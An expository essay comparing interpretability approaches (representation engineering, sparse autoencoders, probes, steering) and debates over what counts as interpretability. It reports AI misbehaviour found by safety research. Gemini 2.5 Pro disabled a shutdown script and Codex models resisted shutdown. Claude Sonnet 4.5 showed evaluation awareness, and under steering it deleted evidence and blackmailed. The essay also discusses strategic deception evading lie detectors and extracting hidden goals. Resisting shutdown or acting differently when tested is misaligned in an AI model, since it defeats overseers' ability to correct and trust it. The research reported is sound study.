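Averaging by label removes whatever varies independently of the label, whereas LAT relies on well-chosen prompts and pairs to remove it. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they left out the template in a test on how pleasant a scenario was. They also found that, with small samples, a few runs did much worse than the rest because the principal component had captured some superficial feature.

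Under suitable conditions, the method recovered more information from the model than was evident from its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to provoke common misconceptions, three LLaMA-2 chat models averaged 32% accuracy under standard scoring, which takes the model's most probable answer. Selecting answers with a LAT reading of truthfulness gave 57% to 61% accuracy, depending on the examples used to build the reading.

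Adding a fixed honesty vector to the 13-billion-parameter model raised its standard score from 35.9% to 42.4%, and recomputing the vector for each input raised it to 54.0%, with more than three times the computation. Zou and colleagues reported that instructing the model to be truthful had not helped. Instructions did beat every steering vector on AxBench, but the task there is to bring up a topic, which is easy to request in words. The honesty result is therefore better evidence that steering can do something prompting can't, although it comes from 2023 models, which followed instructions less well than current ones.

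### Whether the theory predicted the win

Supporters of the top-down view have a stronger claim to the result if they expected it than if they explained it afterwards. Part of the pattern was already in print in 2023. Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how good a situation is for the person in it, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They tested whether each direction separated better scenarios from worse ones, whether adding or subtracting it made the model's continuation of a story happier or less happy, and how much accuracy fell when they removed it.

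In the 2023 comparison, logistic regression classified best but hardly changed what the model wrote, while difference-in-means did best across the three tests combined. AxBench found a similar split fifteen months later, on other models and hundreds of other concepts. The 2023 results had already given readers good reason to favor difference-in-means.

However, that comparison was an empirical finding about methods, and it doesn't follow from the argument about complex systems. If the autoencoders had won, a supporter of representation engineering could have claimed their latents as representations, because a latent's direction is also a pattern across the whole activation. The definition in Zou's talk allows this, since it counts both weights and activations as representations and includes probing among the methods. Under that definition, almost any method that reads activations belongs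 to the top-down programme, so a win by any of them would have fit the theory. Only a win by a method that ignores representations could have counted against it, and prompting, which is such a method, won AxBench's steering test.

Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer with a narrower definition, under which work counts as top-down only if it starts from the property of interest. This rules out autoencoders. The top-down view would then predict that starting from the property works better, and the detection results are consistent with that. But researchers who start from the property usually also have labels for it, and the labels alone may explain the advantage.

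### LAT's poor showing on AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested LAT, the programme's own reading method, in AxBench. It did clearly worse than difference-in-means at both detection and steering. If the success of difference-in-means supports the top-down view, the failure of LAT ought to count against it.

Whether a method used labels explains its detection score better than which programme it came from. Difference-in-means, the linear probe and the latents chosen with labels all detected well, while each programme's label-free method (LAT and the catalogue latents, respectively) did badly. This is a problem for the top-down view, because Zou presents not needing labelled data as one of its advantages. Labels don't explain the steering scores, though, since the linear probe used them and steered worst of all these methods.

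Supporters can fairly object that AxBench didn't test LAT as its inventors intended. Wu and colleagues paired activations at random from their training texts and describe no template to make the model think about the concept. Two random tokens from two random replies differ in topic, grammar and much else, as in the example where the principal component captured topic instead of truth. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, pairs an example from one class with an example from the other, which is closer to the honesty set-up.

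The objection is only partly convincing. Zou and colleagues themselves reported that random pairs often work well, and they used them by default. On AxBench, difference-in-means also ran without a template, on activations from the same texts, yet it had the highest detection score of any method. A fairer trial would give both methods contrasting prompts and test whether LAT then matched difference-in-means. Even if it did, the benchmark would still show that difference-in-means works better on ordinary data.

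One could also reply that LAT was only a starting point. Zou and colleagues called it a baseline and allowed for alternatives, so the programme can drop it without giving up any principle. But a programme that isn't committed to any particular method deserves less credit for whichever one works best, especially when linear probes were already seven years old.

### From one failed method to a failed programme

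Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest two reasons why sparse autoencoders have disappointed. Some concepts may be spread too widely across the network, or the model may not use a neat set of human-understandable concepts at all. Either would be a problem for decomposition in general. Alternatively, the parts may exist and autoencoders may be poor at finding them, which the DeepMind team could not rule out for harmful intent.

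There are independent reasons to doubt sparse autoencoders. In *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter lists their known faults and proposed fixes. For example, autoencoders trained from different random starting points don't find the same latents. The commenter also points to newer methods that try to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. When a tool has known faults, its failure is weaker evidence that there was nothing to find.

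The longer record that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe is more damaging, but its items don't all belong together. Saliency maps highlight parts of an input rather than break a network into components, and Zou and colleagues discussed them separately from mechanistic interpretability in 2023. Two other items concern single neurons, which researchers had already found unreliable and hoped to replace with sparse autoencoders. That leaves the autoencoders and a circuit analysis with mixed results. This record is a fair reason to spend less on the programme, but it is too short and too varied to show that decomposition cannot work.

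A model's size is a weaker argument for top-down interpretability than it seems. A paragraph can't capture everything a terabyte of weights does, but explaining why a model refused one prompt takes only an account of the parts that mattered in that case. Short top-down summaries lose edge cases too. Zou and colleagues built a detector for immoral inclinations that also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They thought the phrase's strong association with immoral behaviour might explain this. If so, the detector may not reliably track intent.

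Models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott consider a strong argument for studying whole representations. This is good evidence of redundancy, and it counts against the view that every layer performs one indispensable step. But Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that safety depends on edge cases. Overall behaviour is an average over many inputs, so a model may keep it after losing a layer and still fail on those cases.

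Other supporters of the top-down view draw a milder conclusion. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues call for research on both approaches and hope for "staircases" between the two levels, and Zou says in the talk that combining them could be interesting. *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the two as complementary views of the same models. Someone can think representation engineering is worth pursuing, and even that it deserves more of the funding, without thinking decomposition is hopeless.

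### Simple directions in a complex system

The winning methods are also simpler than a theory of complex systems would lead one to expect. A single weighted sum of activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even on new kinds of prompts. If models were as tangled as Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, harmful intent might well have been scattered through the activations in a way that no weighted sum could pick out. The weighted sum's success supports the linear representation hypothesis, on which the losing side also relies. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly see the improved steering they got from latents as showing how much linear methods can reveal about the inside of language models.

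Supporters of the top-down view can reply that they expected to find simple quantities at a high level. Temperature is a single number that summarises the motion of countless molecules, even though the gas itself is complicated. Similarly, the score $v \cdot x$ adds up contributions from hundreds or thousands of entries. A direction could therefore be a simple part of the model or a summary of a very complicated process, and it would detect harmful prompts equally well either way.

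Real gases depart from the ideal gas law at high pressure and low temperature, where the size of the molecules and the forces between them begin to matter. Physicists know this from experiment and can explain it with statistical mechanics, which Zou himself says underwrites the law. Representation engineering has no comparable theory of when a direction for honesty will stop tracking honesty. Zou answers that, in practice, vectors built from about 128 examples in a narrow format work well in quite different settings. He also accepts that a measurement tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, which would be a problem if developers trained models against an honesty detector.

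Telling the two pictures apart requires knowing how the network computes a direction and then uses it, which the detection and steering benchmarks don't measure. If a few identifiable components write most of the signal and a few others read it, the direction is a natural starting point for decomposition. If thousands of components each contribute a little, the complex-systems picture looks more plausible.

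Zou and colleagues came close to the question in an experiment on risk. They defined the risk of an action $a$ in a situation $s$ as the expected loss over the situations $s'$ that might follow,

$$\text{Risk}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max(0, -U(s'))\right]$$

where $U$ is the utility of an outcome. They proposed to read probability and utility from the model's activations, combine them by this formula, and compare the answer with a direct reading of risk. Agreement would suggest that the model's concepts fit together in an orderly way, though the model might still arrive at risk by some other route. The plan also resembles decomposition, with whole concepts as the parts, and Zou and colleagues do in fact list "decomposition" among the marks of the top-down approach.

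## The case that a probe used as a classifier is not interpretability

Supporters of the top-down view count the linear probe among their own methods, so they can treat its win as a win for interpretability. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, thinks that in most cases it isn't one. He argued this in a 2025 exchange with Neel Nanda, who co-wrote DeepMind's post on its negative results, and copied it into the comments under that post.

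### How to read a baseline's win

Sparse autoencoders looked impressive on several tasks until somebody tried a simpler method. Marks thinks such a result supports two conclusions. First, the task was easier than it seemed, so success at it is weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful. Second, interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than people thought, so it matters less.

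If the simpler method is itself an interpretability method, one part of interpretability research loses credit and another gains it. If it isn't, safety researchers need the field as a whole less than they believed.

Marks applied this rule to three cases, two of them from his own research. The first was an auditing game in which teams tried to uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using sparse autoencoders. Since the search didn't involve the model's internals, Marks counted this almost entirely against interpretability. In the second case, Kantamneni and colleagues found that linear probes, like sparse autoencoder latents, can expose flaws in a dataset. Marks called the probe arguably an interpretability technique, so he mostly shifted credit from sparse autoencoders to other interpretability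 methods.

The third case was a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions from short biographies but also picked up their gender. Marks and his colleagues had removed the gender signal by switching off latents that a person judged irrelevant to the task. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had expected and became less confident that his method would work on harder ones.

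Marks says that linear probes almost never count as interpretability, even though they read the model's internals. If researchers ignore the probe's direction and use only its classifications, he thinks they should count it as a non-interpretability baseline. On this view, activations are convenient inputs for an ordinary classifier, and fitting a classifier to them takes no more understanding than fitting one to any other numerical data.

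Marks doesn't define what it means to use the direction, but his examples suggest that it means a person learning something from the direction and acting on it. Kantamneni and colleagues looked up the texts on which a probe scored highest to find out what it was responding to. In the biography task, a person decided which latents to remove by judging what each one meant.

### Two readings of the harmful-intent result

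Under Marks's rule, DeepMind's test of harmful-intent detectors supports opposite conclusions depending on whether the dense probe counts as an interpretability method. If it does, then one interpretability method scored 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and another, sparse autoencoders, did worse. That result counts against sparse autoencoders and in favor of probes, but it favors the field as a whole because the field can offer a nearly perfect detector.

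Smith and colleagues responded largely in this way. The probe's performance surprised them, and they expected probes to be useful for monitoring leading models with little compute. They speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, and turned to other interpretability projects, such as studying how models differ and examining models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

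If the probe is not an interpretability method, its success in the DeepMind test does not count as a success for either the top-down programme or the mechanistic one. The researchers used the probe's score and did not steer with its weights or try to work out what the weights represented. By Marks's standard, an ordinary classifier solved the task, and detecting harmful prompts is another job that doesn't require interpretability.

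How much this result should lower someone's opinion of the field depends on what they expected. Marks had seen no strong reason to think interpretability would help with this task, so the result should change his opinion little. Smith and colleagues chose the task partly because they thought sparse autoencoders might have an advantage there, so it should change theirs more.

The probe on a few sparse autoencoder latents, which scored lower than the dense probe, also only classified inputs. This is part of Marks's separate objection to treating the experiment as a test of sparse autoencoders. If neither probe counts as interpretability, the gap between their scores can't show that interpretability did worse. The case for needing the field less must then rest on the dense probe's near-perfect score alone.

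One step of the study did involve interpretability by Marks's standard. Smith and colleagues cleaned the data after working out what the question-mark latent detected, so the probe succeeded partly because a person understood a latent. Inspecting a linear probe's highest-scoring texts might have exposed the same problem, but that also uses the probe's direction, so cleaning the data that way would still have counted as interpretability.

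### Steering vectors as uninterpretable baselines

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues counted linear probes and sparse autoencoders as interpretability methods, but classed steering vectors with prompting as "simpler but uninterpretable baselines".

They also tested two other interpretability methods. The logit lens multiplies an activation by the model's final output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had to answer at that layer. The tuned lens also applies a learned linear adjustment.

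Bhalla and colleagues described all four interpretability methods in one framework. Each method translates an activation $x$ into a list of readable features $z$. A researcher changes one feature and translates the list back:

$$z = \sigma(xD), \qquad z_i \to \alpha \max(z), \qquad \hat{x}' = z' D^{-1}$$

Here $D$ is a matrix of feature directions, $\sigma$ is a function that often leaves its input unchanged, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For the logit lens, $D$ is the model's output matrix. To push the model towards coffee, the researchers made the "coffee" token's score the largest, then used an approximate inverse of $D$ to convert the scores back into an activation. For probes, they added a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activation, as they did with steering vectors.

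Bhalla and colleagues tried to steer GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B towards ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, as the models continued 210 open-ended prompts. They checked whether the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens and had another language model rate the text for coherence. The coherence ratings correlated with human ones at between 0.71 and 0.94, depending on the model.

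The two lenses generally worked best among the interpretability methods, producing the right word about 50% to 60% of the time while keeping coherence within one point of its normal level. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. The probes classified their training and test sentences with 100% accuracy, but Bhalla and colleagues suspect the probes learned accidental features of those sentences. They blame bad labels for the sparse autoencoders' results, since a latent labelled "references to coffee" might actually encode beans. Prompting did better than all the interpretability methods, although the researchers couldn't test it on GPT-2 small, which doesn't follow instructions.

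These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models are small and old, and checking for a single word is an easy test. AxBench tested hundreds of concepts and independently found that prompting steered better.

The classification still matters, and it is hard to defend. Bhalla and colleagues built the probes and steering vectors from the same sentence pairs, applied them in the same way, and found that they pointed in similar directions. A difference-in-means vector also gives a reading, $v \cdot x$, and AxBench scored the same vector on both concept detection and steering. This weakens the argument that a probe makes a prediction about a named concept, whereas people build a steering vector only to push the model.

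The boundary therefore seems to follow each tool's usual purpose. Marks also classifies by use but reaches the opposite conclusion about probes. Anyone who accepted Marks's view of probes and Bhalla and colleagues' view of steering vectors would exclude the most common uses of both methods from interpretability.

### Broader definitions of interpretability

Other researchers, such as Wu and colleagues in AxBench, count both difference-in-means and linear probes as interpretability methods, and compare them with prompting and fine-tuning, which they do not. They name uninterpretability as a limitation of prompting and fine-tuning. They credit only ReFT-r1 with interpretability advantages over prompting, and it uses a single vector to both detect and steer. Difference-in-means also uses one vector for both, so the argument plausibly extends to it.

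Bereska and Gavves draw the widest boundary. They recognise four kinds of interpretability:

- Behavioural work studies only inputs and outputs.
- Attributional work traces an output to parts of the input.
- Concept-based work looks for high-level concepts in the model's representations, and includes supervised probes and representation engineering.
- Mechanistic work seeks the precise computations that lead from input to output.

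Under this scheme, even some black-box analysis counts as interpretability, so a probe easily qualifies. But Bereska and Gavves warn that probing alone does not support conclusions about causes or behaviour.

Sharkey and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability by its aim, which is to understand how a network makes decisions. They say people have this understanding when they can use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A detector that nobody investigates further doesn't meet this definition, because its user has no knowledge of the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues do include probing for concepts as one of the field's two main approaches, but they say probes only generate hypotheses for causal tests to confirm. They describe activation steering as a control method that grew out of interpretability.

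The strictest standard comes from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which says mechanistic interpretability should provide an algorithm that people can follow and that faithfully simplifies what the network does. Researchers can test faithfulness with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input but replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another input.

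Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first adds the first two and stores the result along some direction. We run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the component along that direction with its value from 4 + 5 + 6. If we are right, the network should add the remaining 3 to the stored 9 and output 12. If the network never used the stored sum, a probe could still read it accurately, but the swap would leave the output at 6.

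Geiger and colleagues include activation steering and sparse autoencoders among the methods that their theory unifies. Linear probing isn't on their main list, presumably because a probe reads activations without changing them. Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, they compare neural networks to the weather, but they treat the search for high-level variables as part of mechanistic interpretability. They also point out that researchers can measure and change every part of a network exactly, which meteorologists can't do with the weather. Both research programmes therefore include steering.

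The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes as among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. Another survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), lists them among the field's methods but warns that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Marks's use of the term is therefore narrower than common usage. But common usage doesn't refute his point about credit, because a field can rely on logistic regression without deserving credit for everything logistic regression achieves.

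### Comparing the definitions

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) distinguishes measuring with probes from intervening by steering. The table divides these into four uses and gives the verdict on each under the six views. None of these researchers explicitly classifies all four uses, so several entries are inferred from their definitions.

| Use | Marks | Bhalla and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Bereska and Gavves | Sharkey and colleagues | Geiger and colleagues |
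|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, using only the verdict | No | Yes, for probes | Yes | Yes, concept-based | Fits their list of methods but not their aim | Not by itself |
| Evidence of what a layer encodes | Probably yes | Yes, for probes | Yes | Yes, concept-based | Yes, as a source of hypotheses | Only with an intervention |
| Control by steering | Unclear | No, for steering vectors | Yes | Yes, concept-based | A control method derived from interpretability | Yes |
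| Causal test of a direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Marks's view of steering is unclear because his wording is inconsistent with his examples. An engineer who steers a model uses the direction but may learn nothing about what it represents.

Causal tests count as interpretability under all six views. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Geiger also worked on AxBench and on the review by Sharkey and colleagues. The views differ most on detection and steering, the two uses that the benchmarks measured. Whether those scores show success at interpretability depends on how it is defined.

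### Whether the dispute is only verbal

Everyone accepts that the dense probe detected harmful intent very well, that it read activations, and that the test used only its score. Given those facts, Marks's classification and Wu and colleagues' differ only in how they use the word "interpretability".

There is still disagreement about future tasks, however. Probes need labelled examples that separate the property of interest from everything else, and Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where nobody can collect such examples. He attributes only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's thinking without data that isolate the relevant part.

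For example, a model might report what it believes, or what it thinks the human believes. The two policies give different answers only when the human is wrong, and in those cases the human's labels will be wrong too. A probe trained on these labels could learn to track either policy, and its accuracy on similar data wouldn't show which.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would otherwise put into interpretability. This disagreement is about what data people can build, so defining interpretability will not settle it. Researchers could make progress by choosing tasks where suitable labels seem unavailable, then giving one team access to the model's internals and another team an equal budget for making data.

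Another respondent accepted both of Marks's conclusions about baselines, but thought the need for interpretability might grow. Black-box methods can now answer many questions about why a model behaves as it does, but they may not be good enough later. On that view, a baseline's win on current models is weaker evidence about the field's long-run value.

### Claims of progress and funding

Whether a probe counts as an interpretability tool affects what researchers can claim from the same experiment. Sharkey and colleagues say that the most demanding evaluations compare interpretability tools fairly with competing methods on real tasks. If a probe is an interpretability tool, researchers must compare DeepMind's harmful-intent probe with a method from outside the field, such as a classifier that reads only the text of the prompt, before they can claim any advantage for interpretability. If the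 probe is itself the competing method from outside the field, the study contains no interpretability success at detection.

If difference-in-means counts as interpretability, as Wu and colleagues classify it, then interpretability narrowly wins at detection on AxBench, where difference-in-means scored 0.013 higher than prompting. Under Marks's standard it does not win, because every method in the detection test was used only as a classifier. The steering result depends less on the definition. Prompting beat every method that steers with a vector, so interpretability lost whether or not it includes difference-in-means.

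Funders face a similar choice. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. A funder that followed the review's list of methods would consider grants for better probes, while one that followed the review's stated aim might ask applicants to show how a probe would improve knowledge of the model's mechanisms.

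The harmful-intent result gives both funders a reason to spend less on sparse autoencoders for classification tasks with plenty of labels, but they would move the money to different places. A funder who counts probes as interpretability can spend it on building and testing more probes under the same programme. On Marks's view, building such detectors is worthwhile safety engineering that should compete for a monitoring budget, and interpretability grants should go to problems for which nobody can produce the labels.

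Some researchers have already changed their work along these lines. In the discussion under DeepMind's post, one commenter who had worked on related experiments reported becoming less optimistic about interpretability in general. The commenter had largely left mechanistic interpretability for evaluations and what they called "model internals", a label that covers probes without implying that they explain the model.

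## The case that usefulness matters and the label does not

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which ran the harmful-intent study, thinks arguments over definitions matter little. It explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now picks problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe. It says the new approach is not mechanistic interpretability and doesn't much care what people call it.

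They do offer a classification, which separates using a model's internals from trying to understand the model.

| | Aim: to understand or explain behaviour | Any other aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as steering or monitoring with probes |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

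The team used to work only in the top-left box. It now works in every box except the bottom-right.

### Choosing a task before a method

The change came out of the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the researchers tried to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately at a given level of sparsity. Scores improved, but nobody could say what a better score meant or how much error was acceptable. The researchers learned more once they used the autoencoders for specific tasks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good for generating explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

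Google DeepMind now recommends starting from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would make advanced AI safer. Researchers usually can't measure progress toward it directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track the goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, the proxy task is to find a current model that does this and suppress the difference.

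Researchers should try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that he was a "big convert to probes". His team is still open to using a complicated method if simple ones have failed and it does better on the task.

Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve the model's internals. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, had confused it. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation. The explanation may not cover other models, since Palisade, a research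 group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic used 100 "honeypot" scenarios that each gave the model a chance to benefit from misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model did not misbehave in any of them. But in more than 80% of its responses, it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. The perfect score might therefore be weak evidence of how the model would act outside tests.

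Anthropic's interpretability researchers tried to suppress this evaluation awareness by steering. They collected 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were sparse-autoencoder latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In one pair, one prompt described an AI being tested and the other an AI talking with a user. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtracted one from the other, and steered away from the result at every token. This is a difference-in-means vector with one example on each side, far fewer than the 200 or more that gave Braun and colleagues stable vectors.

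Steering away from any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing significantly less often, and with some vectors it also began to misbehave. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8–9%, while most vectors produced 1–5% or none. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

Google DeepMind reports that the best vector came from one of the prompt pairs and that sparse autoencoders did not beat it, though the team had expected them to help with an abstract concept like this one. People had worked on autoencoders for years in the hope of finding cleaner directions. The team also thinks steering suited the problem better than fine-tuning on more realistic tests would have, because the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of making such tests.

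The result is weaker evidence about which method is better. Anthropic set the steering strengths by trial and error and gave all the latents the same length, while the prompt-pair vectors kept their different lengths. Stronger steering could therefore explain some of the difference. Anthropic also steered the model in longer conversations with an AI auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour. In those tests, Anthropic singled out two vectors for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from a prompt pair (fictional versus real scenarios), and the other was the "fake or suspicious content" latent.

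Nor did steering reveal much misbehaviour on Anthropic's other tests of the same model.

| Test | Responses that mention testing, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, most effective vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On research sabotage, "a few percent" means one to a few responses out of 50, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. The largest effect that any of the 14 vectors had on any of the three tests was the jump from 0% to 8%. Anthropic took the small effects as a sign that the model's improvement was partly genuine.

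### Whether steering caused the misbehaviour

Anthropic also steered with ten random latents to check whether any vector of that size would have the same effect. These reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. The control is good evidence for the chosen latents because Anthropic gave the random ones the same length. It is weaker evidence for the prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths varied, and one of those reportedly produced the headline result.

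A vector meant to capture evaluation awareness might also mix "this is a test" with "behave ethically", and subtracting it would then remove some of the model's ethics too. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the latents don't seem to represent ethics. Google DeepMind raised the same concern and also doubted that it explained the result.

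One response shows why it is hard to be sure how steering changed the model's behavior. In the scenario, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's confidential techniques with students, which a compliance scan is about to expose. Without steering, the model refused to delete the files and never mentioned a test. After Anthropic subtracted the vector for testing versus conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. An unspoken suspicion of being tested may have been holding the unsteered model back. But Anthropic notes that unsteered models usually reason aloud before misbehaving in these scenarios, so the steering may instead have impaired the model's reasoning.

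Anthropic also looked for the link without steering. It sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, excluded those that mentioned testing, and checked whether the activity of four of the latents predicted which of the rest were misaligned. The predictions were better than chance, but weak. This supports the idea that evaluation awareness affects the model's ordinary behaviour, though it seems to explain little of the variation.

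A cleaner check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation, so that researchers can compare a steered model's behaviour with the behaviour they trained in. Researchers have no known behaviour to compare against for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The steering result is a good reason to distrust the score of 0%, but it doesn't show that the true rate is 8%.

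### Steering in later system cards

Anthropic has continued to examine its models' internals for signs of evaluation awareness. It repeated the experiments on suppressing evaluation awareness when it assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In the same assessment, it monitored feature activations while investigating cases where the model deceived by omission.

For another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic left out the full results of one set of misalignment tests. In a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the company explains that the model often mentioned being tested and was probably aware of it even when it didn't say so. A developer that can't use steering to suppress this awareness may have to discard the test.

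The problem persisted in 2026. In its June system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the effects on behaviour have been modest. These audits all come from one company, so they show that Anthropic finds the internals worth checking, but not that the practice is standard.

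### When a proxy task stops tracking the goal

Researchers who optimise for a proxy task may improve at it without getting closer to their goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could fail, test on different data, and replace a proxy that no longer measures progress toward the goal.

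This advice helps only if researchers can tell when that has happened, and the goal usually concerns models that don't exist yet. Prefilling, for example, means writing the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. The team found this surprisingly effective for extracting secrets from current models. A commenter on the post replied that more capable models will learn to recognise the trick, so its success today may be misleading. They suggested training current models to know about prefilling, then comparing prefilling with methods that use the models' internals.

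Nanda accepted that specially trained models can test a narrow prediction about future systems, but he doubted that open-ended exploration of them would reveal much. He preferred real models that show the problem without special training, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Real models are more realistic but may lack the ability that matters later. Special training can supply that ability, though perhaps in an artificial form.

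### Near-term payoff and deep science

In the comments under Google DeepMind's post, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that asking how a project will be useful steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had the theories. He wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know in advance whether a safety method will work. He later clarified that he meant most of his criticism for other parts of the field, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than those.

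Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. Ngo doubts that it does so reliably. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle this, because people remember them for curiosity that led to discoveries, and we can't tell from their cases how often curiosity produces nothing.

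David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, argues that researchers should use AI to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). He compares this to Galileo's use of glass from Murano, near Venice. In 1600, Murano's glassmakers were making spectacles, which helped many people. A few years later, Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. A reader pointed out that Galileo hadn't looked up at random, because he was already trying to answer the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay.

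With that correction, the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The Google DeepMind team also wants some people to do basic science, though its members disagree about how many. The team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could show whether the findings are real. It believes researchers already drift towards curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, and that the next person to join the field should therefore probably be more pragmatic.

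The Sonnet 4.5 result came from curiosity. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. Here, aiming for a higher rate of misbehaviour would have ruined the experiment, because the researchers would have been selecting vectors that cause misbehaviour. The DeepMind team accepts this, but thinks Lindsey's team is better placed to explore freely because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

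### Useful tools that teach little

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares safety methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing software by changing settings until the fault goes away. The fix may hold for a while, but nobody can predict which later change will break it. Gao thinks that understanding a safety method makes it more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to show some warning signs before it fails. His criticism applies to the Sonnet 4.5 vector, because Anthropic admits that it doesn't yet understand the mechanism behind its result.

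*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the criticism. Pragmatic researchers say they value both understanding and results, but the post predicts that results will crowd out understanding because projects survive by beating black-box baselines. It advises researchers to commit to one or the other.

Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, teams in the auditing game described by Marks had to learn something about the model, not merely raise a score. Similarly, a researcher who thinks one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests can predict that removing the direction will make the model comply, and then test that prediction. But this reply covers only tasks designed to test understanding. If the task is simply to make the model stop mentioning tests, a vector can succeed even if nobody understands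 it.

If the most understandable tools were also the most useful, researchers could pursue either goal and achieve both. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 sparse autoencoders trained on three small open models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each latent and then predict which new texts would activate it. They scored usefulness by steering the models with the latents and grading the answers as AxBench does.

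They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient, which, ignoring ties, is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked oppositely}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The rank correlation between the autoencoders' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means no relationship. The more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among autoencoders with about 50 latents active per token, and there was no clear correlation among those with several hundred.

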